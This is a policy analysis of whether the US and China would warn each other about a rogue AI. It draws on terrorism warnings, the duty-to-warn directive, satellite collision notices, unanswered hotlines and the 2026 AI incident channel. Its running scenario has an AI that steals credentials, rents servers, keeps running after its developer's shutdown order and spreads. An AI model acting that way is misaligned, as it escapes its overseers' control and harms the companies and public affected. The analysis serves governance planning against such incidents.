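The 48 hours passed without an attack. On 19 March Putin told senior FSB officers that the Western warnings resembled "outright blackmail" and were meant to intimidate Russians. Three days later gunmen stormed Crocus City Hall and killed at least 144 people. They met no significant resistance, and Russian media reported that specialised police took more than an hour to arrive.

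On 29 March the US ambassador accused Russian officials of misrepresenting the warning, and said the written information had been "concrete, timely, and credible". Four days later Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, complained that it had been "too general" to identify the attackers. But Russia could have guarded a concert hall even if the warning did not identify them.

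The evidence is mixed on whether Russia failed because Putin disbelieved the warning. Some American officials suspected that Russian security services had relaxed after several quiet days. At the same meeting on 19 March, Putin told the FSB that its most important work was in Ukraine, so the service may also have lacked attention and staff.

### The duty to warn

American officials attributed both 2024 warnings to their "duty to warn", a policy that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, formalised in Intelligence Community Directive 191 on 21 July 2015. The practice predates the directive, and Newsday (2024) reports that American agencies emphasised it more after al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed mostly Kenyans.

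The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) quotes the main terms of the US duty to warn. An intelligence agency with "credible and specific information" about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and also threats against institutions, businesses and places. An agency can deliver the warning anonymously to protect its sources.

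Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) lists the grounds for staying silent. An agency may waive the duty if:

- the victim or the victim's protectors already know about the threat;
- the victim is in danger only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict;
- there is good reason to think the victim is a terrorist or a supporter of terrorists, an assassin, a drug trafficker or a violent criminal;
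- a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations;
- a warning would do the same to a foreign government that supplied the information;
- there is no reasonable way to deliver it.

The exception for sources and methods could cover a great deal, and outsiders can rarely tell when an agency has used it. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, two press-freedom groups asked four US intelligence agencies for any records on their duty to warn him. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that such records existed. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* (Katsas 2021), reasoning that confirming the records existed could reveal whom the agencies had been watching, while denying it would reveal a gap in their intelligence.

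In 2015 the duty to warn had no basis in any statute. Congress has since referred to it in a law, which PolicyRisk's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials* reproduces, but that law's new requirements concern warnings to Americans inside the United States. The duty to warn an Iranian or a Russian still rests on the directive, which the director of national intelligence can change.

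### Would the rule cover a rogue AI?

The directive's main definition does not require the threat to come from a human. It is harder to judge whether what the AI is about to do meets the definition. The table applies the definition to the rented servers and to a more dangerous case, in which the AI is about to disable a Shanghai hospital's computers.

| Condition | The rented servers | The hospital |
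|---|---|---|
| Killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping | No sign of any | Yes, if patients could die |
| Intentional | Does not arise | Debatable, if the AI only wants the computers |
| Directed at people or a place | Only at companies' machines and accounts | A hospital is an institution |
| Impending | No injury is in sight | Yes |
| Credible and specific | Perhaps, but only about theft and intrusion | Yes, if analysts can see the AI inside the network |

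In the hospital case, a government lawyer could argue that the word "intentional" applies only to killing, so a threat of serious injury would be enough whatever the AI intends. Another could reply that it applies to the whole list. According to emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?*, the directive defines serious bodily injury as injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. A rogue AI that empties bank accounts clearly would not meet that definition.

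The emptywheel article says the NSA had secretly interpreted "serious bodily harm" in other rules to include threats to property, so a major hack might trigger the duty to warn. Techdirt doubted this, because most information about hacking would be so closely tied to the agencies' own operations that they could waive the duty anyway. Even under the broader interpretation, the duty would cover a few fraudulent server rentals only if an agency accepted that they threatened serious harm.

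Amending the directive would be simpler than interpreting its current wording more broadly. In *The Intelligence Community Doesn't Warn About All Attacks Against the US Homeland* (Defense One, 2022), Cortney Weinbaum of RAND proposed extending the duty to warn to cyberattacks, theft of intellectual property and disinformation. Weinbaum wanted to help American companies and citizens, but the same change could cover foreign victims. The director could add to the threats covered any AI system that is acquiring resources and that its developer cannot stop.

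An amended directive would still bind only intelligence agencies, such as the NSA and the FBI, and not AI developers or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would also still excuse an agency from giving a warning if the agency had found the Chinese servers by spying and feared losing its access.

The directive may be most useful for AI as a model for how to organise the decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* collects internal documents showing that the CIA, NSA and FBI have their own procedures for carrying out the directive. An analyst who learns of a bomb plot in Iran therefore doesn't have to persuade colleagues that Iran deserves help, because anyone who wants to stay silent has to find a ground for a waiver.

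### Satellites

Warnings about satellite collisions are far more routine. The US military tracks tens of thousands of objects in orbit and calculates which will pass dangerously close to each other. After a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided in February 2009, the military began screening other countries' active satellites too, and warning their operators, including China's.

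The United States has warned China for years about space debris, some of which China created. In a 2007 weapons test, China blew up one of its old weather satellites, leaving more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track.

A typical notice gives the time of closest approach, the expected distance and the margin of error. These details reveal little beyond what is in the public American catalogue of orbits, which omits the orbits of secret American satellites. The notices once went through the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry, but by 2015 the US military could send them directly to a Chinese contact.

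NASA also wrote to Chinese operators when one of its satellites was in danger, usually asking them to hold still while NASA moved. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that China's space agency had just done the same for the first time, alerting NASA to a possible collision and asking it to hold still while the Chinese side moved. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special permission, so even this small exchange was unusual. This is a single message reported by one official, but it suggests that years of one-sided warnings can eventually lead the other side to reciprocate.

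In such a case, the sender needs the message to arrive, because if both operators dodge without talking, they may collide. Shutting down the two halves of the rented servers poses a similar problem, since each country's shutdown works better if the other knows when it will happen.

Even for possible satellite collisions, the two governments have disagreed about when a warning is due. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid satellites from the American internet service Starlink. Washington replied that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency notice. Both governments could measure the distances and speeds in that dispute, whereas a threshold for rogue AI would depend on much vaguer factors, such as how capable the system is and whether anyone can still stop it.

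### Why hostile governments sent these warnings

Governments gave up little by sending these warnings. A collision notice has almost no downside for its sender, and debris from a Chinese satellite would endanger American ones. Terrorism tips carry more risk, and officials told the Post that naming a specific target to an adversary is unusual because it can expose the source. But the Americans could name Crocus City Hall without explaining how they knew of the threat. They also had citizens in Moscow who might have been in the audience.

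Putin and other Russian officials blamed Ukraine for the Crocus attack, and some alleged American involvement. The United States would have found that allegation much harder to answer if it had known about the plot and said nothing. Because it had warned Russia, Brucker could tell a meeting in Vienna on 11 April that Washington had tried to prevent the attack, and that the warning was one of many it had given Russia since September 2023.

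These warnings did not require friendlier relations either. John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, said after the attack that there would be no security assistance between the two countries. American officials also denied that the warning to Iran marked a change of policy. Leaders who would refuse to cooperate with a rival can still approve a single message, especially when officials have been sending similar ones for years.

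These motives would most encourage a warning about a rogue AI that belonged to neither government, such as a copy that criminals had stolen. They are weaker when the sender's own country made the AI. The United States had not created the cell that attacked Moscow, and it had no American company to protect from the consequences. A warning about an escaped American model would be more like a state reporting its own accident, and it would give the recipient grounds for blame instead of removing them.

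The governments that sent warnings also gave up little advantage by doing so. The deaths of concertgoers in Moscow did not make the United States more powerful, whereas a rogue AI that disabled Chinese AI companies might help their American competitors. The known cases are also a biased sample. As Newsday points out, nobody outside the agencies can tell how often they chose not to warn the target of a threat.

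### When the rival does not believe it

In 2004 American officials warned the Venezuelan government of a plot to kill President Hugo Chávez, a fierce critic of Washington. Stephen McFarland, a former US diplomat, recalled that the Venezuelans were "suspicious and incredulous". Steven Hall, a retired American intelligence officer, wrote that Russian officials can regard American offers to cooperate against terrorists as naive and look for ways to exploit them.

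Such suspicion can be rational. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a rogue AI is on Chinese servers this week, and that Washington would detect one and send a warning half the time. If the official expects a mistaken or deceptive warning from Washington in only one of every 200 weeks with no rogue AI, a warning raises the estimated chance of a rogue AI to about 50 per cent. If the official expects one in every 20 such weeks, a warning raises it to only about 9 per cent.

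An official might take a data centre offline if there seemed to be a 50 per cent chance that the warning was true, but would be unlikely to do so at 9 per cent. Disclosure would then do Washington the same harm but be less likely to make Beijing act, so under the decision rule silence can be the better choice. If American officials expect Beijing not to believe a warning, they may therefore not send it, and Beijing won't learn that it would have been true.

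People who distrust a warning may also treat it as evidence that the sender is behind the danger. PolitiFact (2024) rejected a claim on X that the embassy's alert proved the United States was behind the Crocus attack. A Chinese official might similarly ask how an American agency knew about a rogue AI in Shanghai so quickly unless it had put the system there.

A warning about a rogue AI has one advantage over a warning about a bomb plot, which is that the recipient can check it quickly. The FSB could not confirm the threat to Crocus City Hall by looking at the building, and each day without an attack made the warning seem more likely to be wrong. Chinese engineers could inspect one of the listed servers within minutes. That is worth doing even at 9 per cent, and finding stolen credentials on the first machine would make them much more willing to check the rest. An American warning should therefore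 ask for a quick check first, and for a large shutdown only once the recipient has seen the evidence.

Washington also should not assume that a dismissive reply means Beijing disbelieved the warning. The FSB reported stopping the synagogue plot twelve days before Putin ridiculed Western warnings, and Iran denied receiving a warning that it may have used. Chinese officials might publicly call an American message a smear while their engineers disconnected the servers. Whether the servers went offline would be better evidence of what Beijing believed.

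## Have the United States and China answered each other's calls?

Chinese engineers could check a list of servers within minutes, but someone in Beijing would first have to accept the message. The two governments have agreed to set up several hotlines since the late 1990s. In most crises between them since then, Chinese officials have not answered American calls.

### The lines before September 2026

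| Line | Date | Who uses it | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | 1998 | The two presidents | Secure telephone link |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | Naval and air force officers | Scheduled meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Defence ministers and senior commanders | Telephone, with video since 2015 |
| Two memoranda on military conduct | 2014 | Both armed forces | Notice of major military activities; rules for safe encounters between ships and aircraft. Neither is binding |
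| Cyber contact point | Agreed 2015, set up 2016 | Officials who deal with cybercrime | Hotline |

Sources date the telephone lines differently, apparently because leaders announced each one before officials completed the agreement. Asia Times dates the leaders' hotline to 1997, when President Clinton promoted the idea at a press conference with President Jiang Zemin. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) dates it to April 1998, when the two foreign ministers announced it. Some accounts date the Defense Telephone Link to November 2007, when the defence ministers agreed on it in Beijing. Officials signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, according to Defense News' *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line*. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reports that the agreement followed years of talks and a direct request from President George W. Bush to President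 Hu Jintao.

During the 48 hours' notice for a call on the Defense Telephone Link, one side says it wants to talk, the other agrees, and the two fix a time. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* says Chinese officials need approval at every step, and describes a 48-hour window for calls between the presidents as well. Unlike a written message on the Moscow hotline, a telephone call conveys nothing until somebody answers.

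### Who called, and who did not answer

| Crisis | Who tried to make contact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | President Clinton | Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts |
| Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan, April 2001 | The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher | The Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer |
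| Chinese seizure of a US underwater drone, December 2016 | An American ship, by radio | The Chinese ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer | Neither could reach his counterpart |
| US shooting down of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Austin | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined to talk |

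Accounts of the Hainan collision disagree about how long Chinese officials took to respond. Freeman and McFarland say 12 hours, but Pacific Forum (2022) says 24 and quotes John Keefe, then at the US embassy, who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". The two figures may refer to different calls. By either figure, Chinese officials said nothing to Washington for at least 12 hours while they held an American aircraft and its crew. Pacific Forum also states that nobody used the leaders' hotline, whereas Karson and Koh write that calls on it went unanswered.

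The silence over the balloon lasted much longer. Austin tried to reach Wei within hours of an Air Force F-22 shooting it down, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The Chinese Defence Ministry later said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Austin had last held talks with Wei in November 2022. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Austin's next substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister was with Dong Jun in April 2024, almost 17 months later.

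At least one call did work. In the autumn of 2020 Chinese commanders feared that President Trump might attack China to win votes before the election. Milley used the Defense Telephone Link to tell his counterpart that no such attack was coming. Retired officers and scholars in unofficial talks had already told the Pentagon about this fear, according to Freeman and McFarland, so Milley knew what to say.

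Americans made all of these calls, so the record offers almost no evidence about whether Washington would answer Beijing. The best-known Chinese warning came in 1950, when Beijing said through intermediaries that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Washington did not ask whether to take the warning seriously, the forces crossed, and China entered the war. The table also probably understates how often calls are answered, because officials have more reason to publicise an unanswered call than a routine conversation that went well.

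### Two explanations for the silence

One explanation is that Chinese leaders choose not to answer because they suspect that a good crisis line would make American forces bolder. A pilot on a surveillance flight near China's coast can take more risks if a quick call will settle any accident. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in China Brief, thinks that Chinese leaders have this fear. A Defence Ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, similarly complained in public that Washington should not ask for a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence" in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

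Several Chinese scholars describe silence as a tool. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure", and believes this helps prevent accidental escalation. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that a major power in a crisis wants to avoid accidents, but also to restrict its opponent with little effort and keep its own forces free to act. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of the Chinese military's National Defense University, doubt that hotlines can solve problems in time or address the deeper conflict between the two countries.

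Some of these writers support crisis lines. Hu Bo has called for a new one between regional commanders, and Liu Mei, another Chinese scholar, for one between coast guards. Hu Bo also thinks China cannot talk to the United States as openly as Moscow could, because China is militarily weaker, whereas Moscow was roughly Washington's equal.

The other explanation is that the Chinese system cannot answer quickly. It passes orders down more easily than it passes information up. A junior official who talks to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence, so nobody wants to speak until the top leadership has settled on a position, which Freeman and McFarland think can take days. Even the defence minister may be unable to settle anything. When China Brief examined the subject in 2024, the minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed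 forces, and his job was largely diplomacy.

The timing of the silences helps to show whether China was slow to decide or chose not to answer. Twelve hours in 2001 could easily be the time it took to inform the leadership and agree on a line, but seventeen months is too long for that. Chinese leaders also had time to authorise an answer to Austin and Milley if they had wanted one, because the press had already discussed Pelosi's visit for two weeks. China Brief concludes that the silences are deliberate and that Beijing answers when it fears escalation. That fits 2020, 2022 and 2023 well, but slow decisions explain silence in the first hours of a sudden accident at least as well.

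The distinction matters because better equipment can only help with slowness. Freeman and McFarland endorse Ruhl's proposal for a text-based line on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without replying to it. The official would not have to speak for the government, but the line would not help if leaders wanted to show their anger by not answering.

Routine use may not help much either. Karson and Koh recommend keeping an AI line active with regular exchanges, while Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, argues for reserving the military hotline for true emergencies. The American and Russian risk reduction centres support regular use, since their daily traffic kept the line ready. But according to Pacific Forum, the two militaries already use the Defense Telephone Link for routine business, and China still refused the calls that mattered most. Regular traffic shows that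 a line works and is staffed, but it doesn't give the staff permission to answer.

### Contacts that survived

The 1998 maritime agreement is the most durable of the arrangements. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, treats it as a model for AI and argues that the two governments can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) described the meetings as regular since 1998. China later suspended them over Pelosi's visit, and the officers did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024.

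In November 2024, Chinese Defense Minister Dong Jun declined to meet U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as the first breakdown in a year. Two weeks earlier, however, American and Chinese officers had held their annual maritime meeting in Qingdao as planned, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Refusing to meet a minister sends a visible signal, while cancelling a technical meeting is less noticeable and hurts both navies. Still, officers who discuss the past year's near misses at a scheduled meeting may be no easier to reach at short notice.

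The two governments also talked when relations were much worse. In the 1950s, when they did not recognise each other and President Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons, they agreed to hold regular talks, which continued quietly until Henry Kissinger's visit to Beijing in 1971. By some accounts the talks were little more than organised shouting, but Freeman and McFarland report that they are credited with lowering the risk of war at several important moments.

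China's border with India may offer the most useful comparison. The two armies have fought there, yet they have at least six hotlines between local commanders. According to China Brief, these are the only Chinese military lines that work without the 48-hour procedure. The people at each end know the ground and deal with small incidents, so a call carries little political meaning. China treats other neighbours differently. It set up a naval hotline with Vietnam in 2024, when relations were good, but didn't answer a call from the Philippines in 2023, when relations were bad.

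### Military contacts in 2025 and 2026

After meeting Dong in Malaysia in the autumn of 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up new military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual. They say Beijing often negotiates a new line after a crisis to repair relations, then leaves it unused in the next crisis. The leaders' hotline followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, and a working group on crisis communication followed the quarrels of 2020.

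The September 2026 summit in Washington produced another promise. The two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as one page long with few details.

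Officers have kept meeting since. The crisis communication working group met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that it discussed additional channels and how to communicate quickly. Ten days later, a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman said his side valued strategic communication with the US military, according to Xinhua. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the maritime group met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

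There is no public report that the two sides have signed the memorandum. The delay may be due to Washington rather than Beijing. The Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that divisions within the US administration were slowing the talks and that negotiators hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. At that meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, but the Chinese account does not mention the memorandum (China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

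### A call about a rogue AI

In the crises of 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, Chinese leaders already knew what had happened by the time the Americans called. The caller could offer an apology or an explanation, and Beijing lost little by refusing the call. A caller warning about the rented servers would instead have a list of machines that Chinese companies could shut down that day. The nearest precedent is Milley's call in 2020, when he also told Beijing something it badly wanted to know.

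But Chinese officials would have to know that before deciding whether to accept the call. If Washington asks only for an urgent conversation between ministers, Beijing may assume it is about something else. Washington should say in the request that a rogue AI is running in Chinese data centres, and preferably include a few addresses.

The two states may also have no grievance over a rogue AI. If criminals had released it, or nobody knew where it came from, Chinese leaders would have nobody in Washington to punish by refusing to answer. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren travelled to China to discuss loss of control, and in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) they say they came home convinced that there was a basis for a structured dialogue about it. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that the Hugging Face attack made sustained communication more vital.

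An escaped American model would be closer to the Belgrade bombing. Washington said it had hit the embassy by mistake, and many people in China did not believe it. But the bombing was over when Clinton called, so Jiang could wait several days without making the damage worse. If the AI doubled its servers every 12 hours, as in the earlier example, it would grow from 100 servers to 25,600 during four days of silence. Staying silent to punish Washington would also harm China's own data centres.

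An unrelated dispute could do as much harm. Austin and Milley could not get through in August 2022 because of the dispute over Taiwan, regardless of what they wanted to discuss. Karson and Koh would place an AI line in civilian agencies, since military agencies are especially exposed to such disputes. That would probably help a little, but China also suspended climate talks with the United States over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and in 2014 it left a joint working group on cybersecurity after American prosecutors charged Chinese military hackers. China could likewise stop using a line for AI incidents if the United States imposed sanctions over distillation.

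The seatbelt argument also applies here, though less strongly. A Chinese official could object that American companies will race more recklessly if they expect Beijing to help clean up after an accident. That is a reason to refuse to set up a line, or to demand something in return for it, but a poor reason to ignore a warning about machines in Shanghai.

Slow decisions would remain a problem even if nobody bore a grudge. An official at the Cyberspace Administration might believe the warning at once and still have to wait for permission to reply. Washington could partly work around this by sending the list in writing and asking only for confirmation that it arrived, so that Chinese technicians could begin checking while their leaders decided what to say.

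An unanswered call gives away no secrets. In the earlier example, a warning was worth 30 units to Washington if Beijing acted on it, and disclosure did 20 units of harm. Suppose Beijing answers only one call in six, but acts whenever it answers. The expected benefit falls to 5 and the expected harm to about 3.3, so calling is still worthwhile. But waiting for an answer takes time, so American officials would need to decide in advance how many hours to give Beijing before they act alone.

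Much less is known about whether China would warn the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that China puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring its rival, which would make its officials reluctant to admit that a Chinese model had escaped. Chinese officials also need approval to make a call, as they do to answer one. A Chinese engineer who found the rented servers first might have to persuade several layers of officials, each with a reason to wait, before anyone was allowed to contact Washington.

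## What does the 2026 US–China incident channel commit each side to?

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their governments also agreed to hold another exchange of views that autumn. The channel would be the obvious way for the American agency to send Beijing its list of servers today, but neither government has publicly promised to send a warning, answer one or act on one.

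### From Beijing to New York

The process began with Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue about AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that a ministry spokesman confirmed the plan on 19 May. Bessent named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two governments had last held such a dialogue in May 2024, so the new one would end a two-year freeze.

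At that stage Bessent was talking about misuse by people, not about rogue AI. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Xi used similar language in September, when he proposed jointly guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI". A rogue AI may have no bad actor behind it, so officials who designed a channel around misuse could easily leave it out. But Xi also called for forestalling loss of control in his Shanghai speech that July, which suggests that Beijing would not object to including rogue AI.

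US and Chinese officials planned AI talks for September, the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump had earlier dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media suspected that American warnings were meant to work against China.

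On 20 September Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The talks did not cover chip export controls, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

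The proposal came out of trade negotiations. Bessent announced it with the US trade representative beside him, and the same talks covered tariffs. The link to trade is useful because economic officials from the two countries meet often and have reasons to keep meeting, but it also exposes the channel to disputes about tariffs and chips.

### The two published texts

Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but they published on 25 September, a few hours before the White House released its fact sheet. That document, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), came out late that night, and the Chinese State Council published its own version the next day. The passages on AI differ in only a few words.

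| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Topics | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
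| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses humans. Trump uses it for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. The Chinese government did not use the term.

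The difference is probably harmless if "SI" is only a new name for AI, but it would matter if an American official later took the term literally. The system on the rented servers may be good at stealing credentials and little else, and a lawyer who wanted to avoid issuing a warning could say that no superintelligence was involved. Stating that the two terms mean the same thing would remove the problem.

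The change from "notification mechanism" to "communication channel" is more important. Governments use a notification mechanism to tell each other about particular events, so readers of that term would at least ask which events it covers. A communication channel can go unused for years. Dropping the reference to national security could also widen the channel's scope, but neither government replaced it with another test of what the channel covers.

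The White House described the channel in one 16-word sentence. No signed agreement is public. The 1963 hotline agreement required each side to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly, but the 2026 texts don't include even these modest duties. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

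### What happened in November?

Bessent returned to the subject at a gala in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports him as saying that the two countries planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, and that their dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and maintain human oversight. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him as saying that the dialogue had already begun. The channel itself was apparently still a plan more than six weeks after the summit.

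Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives few details of the guardrails. It reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The next day Bessent said one result was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it applies to AI that armed forces use on purpose and would not help with an AI that had escaped.

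The Korea Times took the promised exchange to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. That meeting took place, but nothing about how the channel operates came out of it publicly. If the promise meant a separate session between officials, no public report confirms that one was held. Officials may have met privately, since governments often settle such details without an announcement.

By 5 December there was no public sign that the channel was working. The presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said American preparations treated the summit largely as a "backdrop" for a Trump–Xi meeting. It would therefore be a natural place to announce the missing details.

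### Whose models does it cover?

Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). "Should be able to" describes an option rather than a duty. The reference to a side's own models may matter even more, because the government that finds a rogue AI is often not the one whose company made it.

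| Model on the rented servers | Does Bessent's description cover an American warning? | Who could warn under it |
|---|---|---|
| An American model that escaped | Yes | Washington |
| An American model that criminals stole | Probably, if a stolen copy still counts as American | Washington, once the developer recognises it |
| A Chinese developer's secret model | No | Beijing, which may not know about the escape |
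| A copy of Kimi K3 that an unknown person started | No | Beijing, although Moonshot cannot see who runs copies |
| A model that nobody has identified | Unclear | Perhaps nobody |

The last row is the most worrying because the model's origin will often be unknown in the first days after a discovery, as it was to Hugging Face. The AI can keep spreading while both governments wait to learn where it came from.

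Limiting the channel to each government's own models may have made it easier to negotiate, because a government that reports on its rival's models may seem to be accusing the rival or admitting to espionage. But that leaves the channel covering the most embarrassing messages, in which a government admits a problem with its own models, and excluding some of the easiest to send, such as a warning about a model of unknown origin.

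A few words from a speech are limited evidence of what the channel covers. The September texts mention "incidents" without saying whose, so the two governments could still read the term to include incidents beyond their own. They could borrow wording from Article 3 of the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow, which binds whichever side detects the danger.

### What should count as an incident?

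A notification threshold is the agreed level of seriousness at which one side must warn the other about an event. No threshold for the 2026 channel is public. Choosing one is difficult because the thresholds that are easiest to verify tend to be reached late, while earlier ones tend to produce false alarms.

| A warning is due when | The rented servers | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
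| The AI has killed or injured someone | Not yet | Never |
| The AI threatens national security | Each government decides for itself | Debatable |
| The developer orders a shutdown and copies keep running | Only after someone identifies the developer | Not during the attack, because OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible |
| An AI, with no person apparently directing it, uses stolen credentials on machines in the other country | Immediately | No, as far as anyone knows, because no Chinese machines were involved |

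The fourth threshold suits the rented servers best. The agency can apply it without knowing who made the model or what the AI's goals are, and it covers the stage when the AI is still acquiring resources. However, criminals also use AI agents with stolen credentials, and an analyst may not be able to tell whether a person is giving the instructions. Mistaking a criminal's agent for a rogue AI would do fairly little harm, because a Chinese cloud company would want to cut off a thief's servers too.

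Too many messages would still be a problem. Suppose American agencies find 1,000 suspicious groups of servers in China in a year, and 10 of them belong to a rogue AI. If the agencies report all 1,000 as emergencies, only 1 report in 100 is real, and Chinese officials will soon ignore them. If the agencies apply a stricter test and report 40, of which 8 are real, 1 report in 5 is real, but Chinese officials never hear about the other 2 real cases.

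Two levels of urgency would ease this trade-off. Washington could ask China for a quick inspection of all 1,000 addresses and mark 40 of the requests as urgent. If each inspection took an hour, the whole list would take one engineer about half a working year. American intelligence officers might object to sending so many addresses, so the non-urgent requests would work best for servers that American companies had found in their own records.

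More than 30 specialists from both countries met in Dubai in November 2025 for unofficial talks focused on sorting AI risks into tiers. They worked through scenarios and tried to understand what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Negotiators could use such scenarios to test any draft. If officials in the two capitals read the same description of the rented servers and disagree about whether a warning is due, the threshold is too vague.

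### Who answers, how fast, and what happens next?

EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent's role suggests that the Treasury, which also runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, would staff the American side. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng's officials deal with trade and finance, so they would have to find the people who can order a Chinese cloud company to disconnect a machine. Before Miami, each government could at least give the other a telephone number that somebody answers at night.

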